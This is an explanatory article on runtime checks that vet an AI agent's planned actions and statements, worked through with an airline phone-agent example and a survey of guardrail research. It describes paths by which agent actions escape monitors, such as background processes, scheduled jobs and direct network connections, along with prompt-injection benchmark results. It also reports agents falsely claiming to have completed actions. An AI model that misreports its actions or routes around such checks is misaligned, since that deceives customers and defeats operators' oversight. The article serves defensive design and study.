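# Runtime checks on what an AI agent says and does, before it takes effect

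## What a pre-action check is and where the idea comes from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides, step by step, what to say to a person and what to do through other software. A pre-action check is a separate component outside the model that compares each planned statement or action with explicit rules, or constraints, such as a cap on refunds, and decides whether it may go ahead. Much of the research literature uses the word "guardrail" for this. The need is clearest when companies let agents answer the phone, because such an agent can move money or read out someone's private details within seconds of picking up.

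### One turn of an agent

An imaginary airline has an agent on its phone line with two tools: `lookup_booking` fetches a passenger's booking, and `issue_refund` sends money back. A caller says that the airline cancelled her flight and she wants a refund. The software around the model, called the harness, passes her words to the model along with the airline's instructions and the conversation so far. The model answers with text to speak, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request that gives a function's name and values for its arguments, such as `issue_refund(customer 4471, $180)`. No money moves until the harness runs the function, which changes the payment system. The harness then returns the result to the model, which either makes another call or speaks. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a test of the language models inside phone agents, lets a model chain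 up to ten tool calls before the caller speaks again. The ordered record of utterances, calls and results is called the trace.

A pre-action check runs after the model requests an action and before the action is executed. Mishra and colleagues describe a phone call that shows what can go wrong. A customer calls a courier company to change a delivery date. The model picks the right tool but gives it a garbled tracking number, runs it before the customer has agreed to the new date, gets an error back, and then tells the customer that everything is confirmed. The customer cannot see the courier's systems and has no reason to doubt the confirmation.

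The airline gives its own agent four rules:

- **R1.** Verify the caller's identity before disclosing a booking.
- **R2.** Refund at most $200 per customer per day.
- **R3.** Never tell a caller that the airline has done or granted something unless it has.
- **R4.** Give no medical or legal advice.

### Two ways to build a voice

Developers build voice agents in two main ways. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two by testing eleven agents on simulated calls to a bank. In a cascaded voice pipeline, one model transcribes the caller, a language model chooses actions and writes the reply, and a third model turns the reply into speech. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio itself, usually with a transcript, though separate services may still run its tools. It can respond faster than a cascade and can use acoustic information that a transcript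 may lose, but the parts of a cascade are easier to inspect and swap. Some products mix the two designs.

This difference matters a lot for a check because a cascade has the reply as text before any sound exists. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends the chained design for approval-heavy work for roughly this reason. The application can run its own logic between the stages and generate speech only once it has an approved answer. With a speech-to-speech model, tool calls still arrive as structured requests, but the reply comes out as audio, and the developer must either hold that audio back or cut it off partway.

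Cutting an agent off partway may be too late. Once an airline's agent has told a caller a passenger's travel dates, the airline cannot make the caller forget them, though it can sometimes recover a mistaken refund. If the agent says something wrong, the caller may already have acted on it before hearing a correction. Corrections can also come too late when the agent replies in writing. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot suggested that he could apply for the bereavement fare retroactively. The airline's employees told him that he could not, but only after he had booked (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him $650.88 (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

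*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes between controllable actions, which an enforcement mechanism can prevent, and actions that are only observable. A sentence is controllable until the caller hears it, and only observable after that.

### What the check receives and what it returns

The check takes the planned item *a*, the trace so far *τ*, and the constraints *C*, and returns one of four verdicts.

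check(*a*, *τ*, *C*) → allow, block, replace with *a′*, or send back with reasons

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theoretical study of such checks, defines nearly the same function with the first three verdicts. Its function contains the constraints and takes scores from judges as an additional input. Judges are trained models that estimate whether an action breaks a rule stated in words.

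*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) builds an in-car assistant around the fourth verdict, sending a draft back. The driver hears a reply, and the harness runs its tool calls, only after the draft passes the check. If the draft fails, the model receives the findings and revises it, for a limited number of rounds. One of the car's rules is that switching on the air conditioning also means closing every window that is more than 20% open. If the driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the model proposes only to switch on the air conditioning, the check returns the draft with the two missing window-closing calls written out for the model to copy.

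The four verdicts have quite different consequences when the model on the airline's phone line proposes a $250 refund. Allowing the refund breaks R2. Blocking it keeps the money safe but leaves the caller waiting for an answer. If the check changes the amount to $200 without telling the model, the model may tell the caller that $250 is on its way, which breaks R3. Sending the proposal back with the cap and the day's total lets the model explain the limit honestly, but the caller waits in silence while it generates another response.

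Under Ray's definition, the check judges each proposal against the history of actions that took effect, which excludes blocked proposals. Suppose the limit is $200 a day and a customer has already received $150 today. The model proposes another $100, and the check blocks it. If the model then proposes $50, the check should allow it, since the total comes to exactly $200. A check that also counted the blocked proposal would reach $300 and wrongly refuse the $50.

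### Instructions, training and review

Meyer and colleagues tested the obvious alternative, writing the four rules into the model's instructions and trusting it to follow them, on their eleven bank agents, with uneven results. The agents passed all 33 calls (three per agent) in which the caller tried a branch-manager bypass, and they withstood commands hidden in the caller's speech on 32 of 33. The instructions also required the agents to offer to freeze a lost or stolen card before replacing it. They passed only 1 of 33 calls when the caller demanded a replacement without the freeze, and 13 of 33 when the caller was merely impatient.

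A single language model graded the calls, with no human labels to check it against. Six of the eleven agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small model, so a stronger agent may well make fewer mistakes. But it would still take in the instructions and the caller's demands as input to the same decision, so a persistent caller could still sway it. Code that checks the order of the steps gives the same result however hard the caller pushes.

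Safety training changes the model itself, before the airline uses it. It can make a model generally less likely to deceive or to hand out private data, but the model's developer does not know that this airline caps refunds at $200. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, classes such training among the methods that scale well but offer no formal guarantee.

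Checks made after a call can use more evidence, because the whole call is on record. Both phone benchmarks grade saved calls this way. Dantas and colleagues consider such checks useful for audits and later learning, but point out that they cannot prevent harm while the agent is running. Checking an entire plan in advance could prevent harm, but a phone call has no complete plan to check, since nobody knows what the caller will say next. That leaves checking each step as it comes. The review calls this the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, but notes that the guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches.

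### Two kinds of error

A check can fail by letting a violation through (a miss) or by stopping a compliant utterance or action (a false block). Ray's miss rate is the share of violations that pass, and his false-block rate is the share of compliant steps that the check stops. He counts a needless replacement as the same kind of loss as a false block. Neither rate means much alone, because a check could avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false blocks by allowing everything.

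Small percentages are also misleading because the miss rate and the false-block rate have different denominators. If 10 of 1,000 planned steps break a rule, a check with a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-block rate catches nine violations and misses one. It also blocks about 20 of the 990 harmless steps, so roughly two in three of its blocks are mistakes.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than language models. Proving in advance that a large program will always behave correctly is often infeasible, so engineers in the field of runtime verification monitor the program while it runs and compare each event with a specification. In a standard example, the monitor flags an error when a Java program stepping through a list fetches the next item without first checking that one exists. The field took its name from a workshop in 2001, though the practice is older.

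*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that intervene rather than only report. They follow a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and operating system security kernels are examples. One policy in the paper forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file. Its monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor to the second state, which has no transition for sending, so an attempt to send ends the program. R1 can be enforced by a similar monitor that has no transition for disclosure until the caller is verified. Schneider also proved a limit on what such monitors can enforce, given that they use only what they have seen so far.

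Killing the program is a crude remedy, and on a phone call it would mean hanging up on the customer. Schneider noted that a monitor could instead replace the forbidden step with an acceptable one. Edit automata followed in 2005 and went much further. They can suppress individual actions or insert new ones, and let the program continue.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addresses a stricter version of the problem, in which the system is a circuit that is too complex to verify and cannot halt or wait for a monitor's decision. The shield reads each output and immediately corrects any that break the rules. In the paper's example, a controller runs the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. If it ever shows green to both roads, the shield turns at least one of the lights red. The shield changes nothing while the outputs obey the rules. The paper requires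 correctness and "minimum interference", an older term for the goal of few false blocks.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied the shield to controllers that learn by trial and error, and described two places to put it. A shield placed before the learner gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield placed after the learner replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe. In either place, the shield has to look ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. The first arrangement is still used. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it as a mask over the available actions at every step of training. The second is the natural model for checking an agent that talks, since nobody can list every safe sentence in advance.

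Ray traces his own gate to this earlier work, then explains where the earlier methods stop applying. A shield relies on a finite model of the world and on software that can tell exactly whether a state is safe. An agent's actions can contain an unlimited range of names, amounts and free text, and some of its rules depend on what a sentence means, which only a fallible judge can assess.

### Which of the four rules code can decide

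R2 is the easiest to check. Code adds up the day's total and compares it with $200, using the customer's identity, the list of completed refunds and a clock that the agent cannot alter. This check is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same verdict.

Code can enforce only part of R1. It can compare the surname and birth date a caller gives with those in the booking, and record a match. It can't block `lookup_booking` until then, because the agent needs the booking to make the comparison. The rule therefore has to apply to what the agent says, and an agent can disclose information in many ways. For example, "The surname doesn't match" reveals no flight, but an impostor learns from it which detail to change. Meyer and colleagues' bank agents correctly handled callers trying to get this kind of hint on only 13 of 33 calls. Searching the reply for the booking's dates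 and flight numbers will catch obvious disclosures, but catching the hint about the surname requires a judge.

R3 divides in a similar way. The trace shows whether a refund went through, but deciding whether a reply claims that it did requires interpreting the reply. Bouchekir and colleagues extract the actions that a draft reply claims and look for matching tool calls, so "I have closed all windows" fails if nothing closed them. "You're all set" makes a claim too, and a list of phrases can't cover every variant. Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 explicit mismatches between what agents said and what they did, spread over ten of their eleven agents. In 14 of them, no tool evidence supported the claim. One agent said that it had cancelled a pending card replacement and ordered a new one, when it had only ordered the new one. Moffatt's case is harder to check because no record of tool calls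 would have exposed the error. A check would have needed the airline's fare rules and an understanding of how the chatbot's sentence conflicted with them.

The in-car system gives a rough idea of how much this division matters. It solved 70% of the tasks about missing capabilities in all three attempts, but 40% of those about ambiguous requests. Much of the checking for missing capabilities is looking things up, such as whether an identifier ever appeared in a tool result. For ambiguous requests, Bouchekir and colleagues note that code can confirm that the agent asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked. There were only ten tasks of each kind, with no baseline reported for either, so some of the gap may be due to a difference in difficulty.

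Code can do almost nothing to check R4. If a caller asks whether it is safe to fly ten days after an operation and the agent says that most people are fine by then, the agent has given medical advice without using a medical word. A filter on medical words would allow that answer, but it would stop the agent from telling another passenger where to find the airport's medical centre.

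## Where the check sits and which actions reach it

A check can only stop payments that reach it, so even code that adds up the day's refunds correctly can't stop a refund that takes another route. Security engineers have long called the requirement that every access to every protected object go through a check complete mediation. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, extends it to every step an agent takes. This is hard to achieve because an agent's software can affect the world in ways other than tool calls. Ableidinger (2026) notes in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent running on a laptop typically inherits its user's access to the network, the files and the credentials in memory. If the agent starts another program, that program usually inherits the same access, and a check on tool calls may not detect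 what the program does with it.

### Four places to put a check

Many tools run as separate programs, called tool servers. The harness sends them requests, often in a standard format named the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A gateway relays these requests and forwards only the ones its policy allows. Examples include the open-source project agentgateway and the enforcement module of the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) released in April. A gateway can read the full arguments of every request it relays, and it can consult a judge, as Google's Agent Gateway does. It receives the conversation only if the harness sends it. Calls to tools that run inside the harness bypass the gateway, as do network connections that code opens on its own.

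A hook inside the harness runs just before the harness carries out a tool call. It can read the tool's name, the arguments and the session so far. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, a newer module of the toolkit, defines eight points at which a check can run, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown, including one before each tool call and one before the final response leaves the agent. At each point, the harness gives the policy a snapshot, which can include earlier calls, approvals and the sensitivity of data the agent has read. The policy cannot use anything the harness leaves out of the snapshot.

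Hooks also have gaps that their makers document. In OpenAI's kit for building agents, checks on tool calls apply to functions that the developer defines. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, these checks do not cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches. The security company Arcjet sells a hook for the same kit, and its *OpenAI Agents agent guard* lists further exceptions. These include OpenAI's Realtime voice sessions, so a phone agent built on those sessions cannot use the hook.

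A policy engine in the agent's process works much like a hook, but it evaluates written rules instead of the harness's own permission settings. It also has the hook's main gap, because it runs only when the harness dispatches a call.

The fourth place is the operating system's kernel, the layer that programs must go through to open a file, start another program or use the network. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attaches checks there. It can refuse an operation or kill the process responsible, and it follows every program that the agent starts, directly or indirectly. It receives much less information than a tool call would provide. It gets file paths, network addresses and the record of which process started which, but not the conversation or the tool name.

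### Fifteen paths, eight placements

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, set out to measure how much each position misses, which people had mostly just argued about before. They list 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect, and eight placements. One placement has no check. Three are gateways: one for tool servers reached over the web, the same gateway with all other outgoing network traffic blocked, and a version that also relays calls to tool servers on the same machine. The other four are the harness's own permission hook, that hook plus a gateway, an in-process policy engine, and the kernel.

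Each pair is labelled by whether the action crosses the check. "Prevented" means something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stops the action. "Depends" means the answer depends on how the developer has connected the parts of the system.

| Path | Web gateway | Full gateway, network blocked | Hook or in-process engine | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool that works only in the harness's memory | no | no | yes | no |
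| 2. File or network operation by the harness process itself | no | no | no | yes |
| 3. Program that the harness starts and waits for | no | no | yes | yes |
| 4. Direct network connection | no | prevented | no | yes |
| 5. Local go-between that acts or relays onward | no | no | no | yes |
| 6. Call to a tool server over the web | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7. Call to a tool server over local pipes | no | yes | yes | yes |
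| 8. Call to a tool server over another local channel | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 9. Tool that itself calls a tool server | depends | depends | no | yes |
| 10. Task handed to another agent | depends | depends | depends | yes |
| 11. Job left with a scheduler or background service | no | no | no | depends |
| 12. Program that keeps running after the call ends | no | no | no | yes |
| 13. Effect produced from the model's text without a tool call | no | depends | no | yes |
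| 14. Protocol request other than a tool call | depends | depends | no | yes |
| 15. Request from a tool server back to the harness | no | no | no | yes |

Paths 2, 5, 11, 12 and 15 escape every placement below the kernel, for different reasons. A program that outlives its call (path 12) passes a check when it starts, but nothing checks what it does afterwards. A scheduled job (path 11) runs outside the agent's process tree, so even a kernel check catches it only if the job later touches something the check monitors.

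The web gateway covers only one path for certain, while the hook covers five and the kernel covers 13. Toyoda and colleagues sorted more than thirty existing systems into the eight placements, mostly from documentation and source code. Gateways were nevertheless the largest group, and ActPlane was the only system they found that enforces a policy in the kernel.

### The test against kernel records

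guardscope itself is a program with two stages. The static stage analyses a product's source code and predicts, for each path, whether the product can check it, with the relevant files attached as evidence. The second stage runs the product and tests the prediction. It replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness, with no language model involved, so that every run contains the same actions. Meanwhile a separate sensor called Tracee records what the host's kernel actually did. guardscope compares the product's own log with that record and classes each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. It accepts a refusal only if the kernel record shows that the effect never happened.

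Before measuring anything, it submits an action that the policy must refuse, and it proceeds only once the refusal appears in the log. This guards against running without a policy. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the Agent Governance Toolkit allows every action if the developer forgets to load a policy, while the dashboard still shows the agent as "governed".

Toyoda and colleagues tested all eight placements on a harness called Pi. They repeated the web gateway test on a second harness, OpenClaw, and got identical counts. Microsoft's toolkit served as the gateway. Its enforcement module is called agent-os-kernel, but here it runs as a gateway, not in the operating system's kernel. They also tested agentgateway as a web gateway. Pi's own permission hook and policy engine served as the two checks inside the harness, and ActPlane served as the check in the kernel.

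Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened direct network connections or accessed credentials. The web gateway checked only the tool calls that travelled over the web. Blocking outgoing traffic also stopped both direct network actions, and the full gateway also checked local tool calls. The hook and the policy engine checked both kinds of tool call but none of the other eight actions. When a gateway was added to the hook, all eight still took effect without any policy evaluation.

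ActPlane, by contrast, missed all seven tool calls but checked seven of the eight other actions, allowing six and killing one process. The other action it missed was a network transmission of a kind it has no hook for. On these figures, a harness hook and ActPlane together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although nobody ran the two together.

Toyoda and colleagues report that the runs confirmed their predictions. This overstates the results for the kernel, because the table lists tool calls over the web and over local pipes as covered, and ActPlane checked neither. The kernel column is better read as the most that a check there could cover if its developers added every necessary hook. Deployment is also fragile at the moment, since ActPlane failed to load on two other kernel versions they tried, and they had to keep the test machine on a version that worked.

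A bigger limitation is that the 15 actions test only four of the 15 paths (2, 4, 6 and 7). Of the five paths that escape every check below the kernel, only path 2 has been tested. The rest of the table is based on careful reasoning about how such systems work. The list of paths came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models, so it may well be incomplete. Also, "checked" means only that an action reached the check, and a badly written policy could still have let it through.

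### Coverage against content

The kernel's wide coverage matters most when an agent can write and run programs. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from software projects, such as running the tests before committing a change, and had an agent produce five action sequences for each. Two of the five obeyed the rule and three broke it. The agent took the forbidden step in a plain tool call in the first violation, inside a script in the second, and through a file that looked harmless to run in the third.

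Three checks at the level of tool calls (a language model, pattern matching and a system that tracks data flows) detected between 34% and 40% of the violations, while ActPlane detected 77%. The systems detected direct violations about equally well, but the tool-level checks caught almost none of the buried ones. This also qualifies the "yes" for path 3 in the table. A hook does receive the command that starts a program, but that command may contain very little information about what the program will do.

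Checks in the kernel have the reverse problem. Zheng and colleagues ran ActPlane on 361 workplace tasks that tempt an agent into unsafe behaviour. Without enforcement, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane prevented this in 78. In the other 28, the harm lay in a chat message, the content of a file, or a change inside a service such as a database, which ActPlane's hooks do not reach. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it, because a harmless operation looked too much like a forbidden one.

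Adding more hooks would not fix the first of these failures. Zheng and colleagues also classified 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 software projects wrote for coding agents. A kernel check can enforce about 45% of these rules. Another 38% require reading what a file contains, and 17% are about reasoning, communication or style. A much larger share of an airline's rules for a phone agent would be about communication, as three of the four rules in the running example are.

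### Closing the other routes

One solution is a network filter that refuses every outgoing connection except those to the gateway, where a check can read the full request. The filter can do this without determining what each connection is for. The two blocked-network placements use this approach, and the kernel records confirmed that it blocked both direct connections in the test. However, the filter also refuses legitimate connections until someone adds them to the allowlist, and it does nothing about a program that only changes local files.

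Vendors give similar advice. Microsoft describes its toolkit as one layer among several and recommends containers and network policies underneath it to catch attempts to escape. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers whose agents do security work to enforce separate limits on files, network and identity, and to refuse the action if a review times out.

Tallam proposes a tidier arrangement in which one component with the whole context makes the decision, and a company's existing network, identity, endpoint and data controls carry it out. An action goes ahead only when every control involved has done its part. On the evidence above, this is the right division of labour, because the decision would draw on the full context and the existing controls would provide the coverage. So far, though, Tallam has built and measured only the core of the policy engine, and nobody has tested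 the whole design on a working agent.

Combining placements below the kernel can add coverage. By Toyoda and colleagues' own table, a hook checks programs that the harness starts, which a gateway misses, while a gateway with a blocked network prevents direct connections, which a hook misses. Their claim that such combinations add detail without adding coverage holds for the five escaping paths, which none of those placements can check, but it is too strong as a general claim. According to the same table, a gateway alone may catch a tool that calls another tool server (path 9), but a hook plus the same gateway will not. It is hard to see how adding a hook could reduce the gateway's coverage.

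The airline can avoid much of this problem more simply, by not letting its agent run code. A coding agent needs to run programs, so its developers have to worry about what those programs do, but the airline's agent only needs to look up bookings and issue refunds. If the harness gives the model only those two tools, the model can't directly start a background program or schedule a job. It could do so only through the tools' own code, which the airline writes and can inspect.

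### Which placement sees the refund

Suppose the model requests `issue_refund(customer 4471, $180)`. If the function runs in the airline's own application, a hook in the harness receives the customer and the amount before any money moves. Pydantic's *Tools*, part of the documentation for a Python framework, gives a very similar example, in which a voice agent's refund function waits for a policy handler. The handler approves refunds up to $100 and denies larger ones with a suggestion to offer the caller a human. If the developer marks the function as needing approval but supplies no handler, the framework refuses every call. This handler checks only the amount of each refund, so it would approve three separate refunds of $100. To enforce R2, the airline's hook must also fetch the day's total.

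A gateway receives the refund request only if the harness sends it to a tool server through that gateway, so it misses the request if the function contacts the payment company directly. A kernel check on the airline's server would record a connection to the payment company but not the amount, so its record would be the same for a refund of $180 or $1,800.

The airline's checks can also miss the refund, without the airline noticing, if it chooses a different type of tool. OpenAI's Realtime interface lets a developer register a remote MCP server, which OpenAI then calls itself. The request never passes through the airline's harness, and a kernel check on the airline's machine has no outgoing call to record. The airline can restore its check by requiring approval for the tool, so that its application receives the name and arguments and must answer before the call runs. It could also register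 its own gateway's address as the server.

The most robust place for R2 is probably beside the payment system, since every refund ends up there, whichever path it took. OpenAI likewise recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. A check there doesn't need access to the conversation.

### Why the spoken sentence gets past all of them

R1, R3 and R4 concern what the agent says, but speech is deliberately not one of the fifteen paths. Microsoft states that its toolkit does not govern what agents "think or say", and Tallam also restricts the five-plane architecture to actions. A harness hook could therefore stop the refund, and the agent could still tell the caller that the money is on its way.

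With a speech-to-speech model, the agent's speech can reach the caller without passing through the airline's server. In the browser setup that Pydantic recommends for OpenAI's models, the caller's browser exchanges audio directly with the model's provider, while the airline's server runs the tools over a second connection. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* describes the same split for phone calls on its live voice service. Over the second connection, the server receives transcripts and copies of the audio, and it can tell the model to stop talking, but it does not control playback. A gateway that handles only tool calls never receives what the agent says. If the audio does pass through the airline's machine, a kernel check there can record that data went out, but not what the agent said.

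In a cascaded pipeline, a harness hook on the final response, like the one in Microsoft's specification, can stop the text before it reaches the speech model. With a speech-to-speech model, the airline needs a check in the caller's player or in a relay that carries the audio.

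## How rules are written and compiled

Wherever the airline puts its check, someone has to write R1 and R2 in a form that code can evaluate. R1 requires a record of whether the caller has passed verification, and R2 requires a running total. Researchers have designed several small languages for such rules, which differ mainly in how much of the past a rule can refer to.

None of them can express R1 until the airline changes the agent's tools. At present the agent must fetch the booking to compare it with the caller's details, so a check can't block the fetch until the details match. The airline can fix this by adding a third tool, `verify_caller`, which takes a booking number, a surname and a birth date and returns only "match" or "no match". The check can then block `lookup_booking` until `verify_caller` returns a match. Without a match, the model receives neither the booking nor any indication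 of which detail was wrong, so it can't reveal either.

### Rules about a single call

In the language of *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), every rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. R2 would look like this:

```
rule @daily_refund_cap
trigger issue_refund
check   exceeds_daily_cap
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is an event, in this case the moment before the agent calls `issue_refund`. When it occurs, the system evaluates every condition listed after `check`, and if all of them are true, it carries out the response, which here is to end the task. The other built-in responses are to run a substitute action, ask the model to reconsider, or ask the user for approval. Asking the user suits a personal assistant better than an airline's agent, because the airline's user is the caller who wants the refund.

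These five lines are easy to read, but most of the rule is in `exceeds_daily_cap`, a Python function that the airline has to write. That function handles the $200 cap, the customer's identity and the day's total. The system keeps a record of the agent's states and actions from step to step, and passes it to the function, which can search it freely. The rule language has no terms for "before", "within a day" or "in total", so a reviewer has to read the Python to know what the rule does.

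Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent and compared each agent with and without them. They gave an agent that writes and runs code 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. It tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories because those programs didn't contain the flaw in question. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

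A simulated household robot stopped carrying out hazardous tasks in all ten hazard categories, including breaking and dropping things, the worst category, where it had completed 79% of them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. A self-driving system obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios, which were chosen because it had previously broken the law in them. These results are strong, but the code agent's rules were developed from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks. The tests therefore show that rules catch the risks they were written for, and provide much less evidence about other risks.

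Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a more restricted language, with rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments:

```
allow issue_refund when amount <= 200
```

Progent collects the rules for the requested tool, checks those that forbid the call before those that allow it, and blocks the call if none applies. A condition can compare an argument with a fixed value, look for it in a list or match it against a text pattern, but it cannot refer to an earlier call. This rule would therefore approve $100 any number of times, as would the refund handler in Pydantic's documentation.

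Progent stores the policy itself between steps, and a language model can rewrite it as the task goes on. After a refund of $150, for example, the model could propose lowering the refund limit from $200 to $50. Before the new policy takes effect, Progent compares it with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. No amount is both at most $50 and above $200, so lowering the limit only narrows the policy, and Progent applies the change automatically. Raising the limit back to $200 later would allow a $120 refund that the $50 limit blocked, so that change is an expansion and needs approval.

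The solver thus guarantees that permissions never grow without approval, but not that they shrink when they should. If the model fails to lower the limit after the first refund, the policy is unchanged and passes the comparison. An airline using this mechanism for R2 would do better to have ordinary code lower the limit.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent runs errands in a simulated bank, chat service, travel site and office. Attackers try to redirect the agent by planting text in the results of its tool calls, a technique called prompt injection. The attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many errands as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. But in both tests the system automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to imitate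 a careless user, so the solver's guarantee did not affect the results. The figures mostly measure how well a model (gpt-4o) can work out which permissions a request needs. On AgentDojo, a policy that the model drafted once and never revised was enough to cut the rate to 2.5%.

### Rules that remember earlier calls

R1 concerns the order of two calls, which neither language can state directly. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C whose language has words for order. With the new tool, R1 becomes:

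```
Before(lookup_booking(booking = b1), True,
       v: verify_caller(booking = b2),
       b1 == b2 && output(v) == "match")
```

In other words, every lookup of a booking requires an earlier verification of the same booking that returned "match". The condition `b1 == b2` matters, because without it a caller could verify herself on her own booking and then ask about someone else's. (`True` means that the rule applies to all lookups.) Agent-C translates the rule into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there exists":

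∀*t*: lookup(*b*) at *t* ⇒ ∃*t′* < *t*: verify(*b*) at *t′*, with result "match"

Between steps, Agent-C stores the trace, including each call's arguments and output, along with any facts it read from the company's databases just before the call. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If the model proposes a lookup without an earlier verification, Agent-C rejects the call, because no later event can satisfy a rule that requires verification first.

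With models whose weights are public, Agent-C intervenes while the model is still writing the call. The model writes the tool's name and then one argument at a time, and Agent-C makes it rewrite any argument of the wrong type. The solver then checks the complete call, and if it breaks a rule, Agent-C discards everything back to the tool's name and samples again. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this method needs, so with their models Agent-C waits for the whole call and resends the entire prompt if the solver rejects it. After a set number of failures, it records an error message that the model receives on its next turn. The small model Qwen3-8B completed 42% of a set of retail tasks when Agent-C intervened during writing, and 37% when it resent the prompt.

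R2 is more awkward. Agent-C's predicates relate calls to one another, but none of them adds up amounts over an unlimited number of past calls, and the trace records the order of events without the time of day. The airline would have to supply a function, perhaps called `refunded_today`, that reads the total from the payment system. The rule is then a precondition on each refund:

```
state(refunded_today(customer)) + amount <= 200
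```

Combining rules can also forbid more than the programmer intended, as Kamath and colleagues point out. Suppose the airline wants a verification and then a confirmation before any refund. Its programmer might write "no refund without an earlier confirmation" and "no confirmation without an earlier verification". The second rule requires verification before every confirmation, even for a question that doesn't need it.

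Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, take the opposite approach and describe the sequences of calls that may happen. Their policies are regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, except that the symbols are tool calls carrying data. R1 might look like this:

```
(verify_caller@checks)+ . lookup_booking(booking=PREDICATE(verified))

def verified(b):
    return any(c.args["booking"] == b and c.result == "match"
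               for c in checks)
```

The plus sign means "one or more times" and the dot means "followed by". The agent may attempt verification as often as necessary, and `@checks` saves each attempt and its result. The lookup may run only if one of those attempts matched the same booking. As written, the policy permits one lookup and then nothing more, because Sapien refuses any tool call that its pattern doesn't allow. The airline would have to add every other legitimate way a phone call might go. An operator for interleaving independent subtasks reduces this work.

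Sapien compiles the pattern into an automaton, like Schneider's "no file read" monitor but with variables attached. Between steps, it stores a set of configurations, each with a position in the pattern and the values saved on the way there. It may need several because the same call can fit a pattern in more than one way. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and both tasks begin with a search of the inbox. The first search could belong to either task, so Sapien keeps a configuration for each. When the agent forwards a particular email, only the configuration where that email came from the search for Acme's invoice permits the call, so Sapien drops the other. It blocks any call that no remaining configuration permits.

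Since a predicate can be any Python function, it could also add up refunds for R2. But the saved values only go back to the start of the task, so if a customer received a $150 refund in the morning, her total would be zero at the start of an afternoon call. Here too the airline needs a total from the payment system.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with over 600 tools. They compared agents using Sapien with unrestricted agents and with agents limited to a simple list of permitted tools for each task. A model drafted both the Sapien policies and the lists. On AgentDojo, agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, their success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agents' rate.

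The security test was unusually strict. An attack counted as ruled out only if the policy permitted no sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal, even if the attacker already controlled the agent and could fool every judge the policy consulted. Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83–87% for the tool lists. On Toolathlon, where the attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, compared with 32% for the tool lists.

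Most of the successful attacks depended on the meaning of some text, such as the body of an email that the agent was allowed to send. One AgentDojo attack, which accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark, only asks the agent to output a certain sentence. No Sapien policy can prevent this attack because it requires no tool call. For the same reason, such a policy cannot cover R3 or R4.

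### Time windows and the origin of a value

A verification shouldn't last forever. The caller may hand the phone to someone else, or a chat session may stay open overnight. Metric first-order temporal logic can express a time limit directly:

□ ∀*b*: lookup(*b*) → ◆<sub>[0, 30 min]</sub> verified(*b*)

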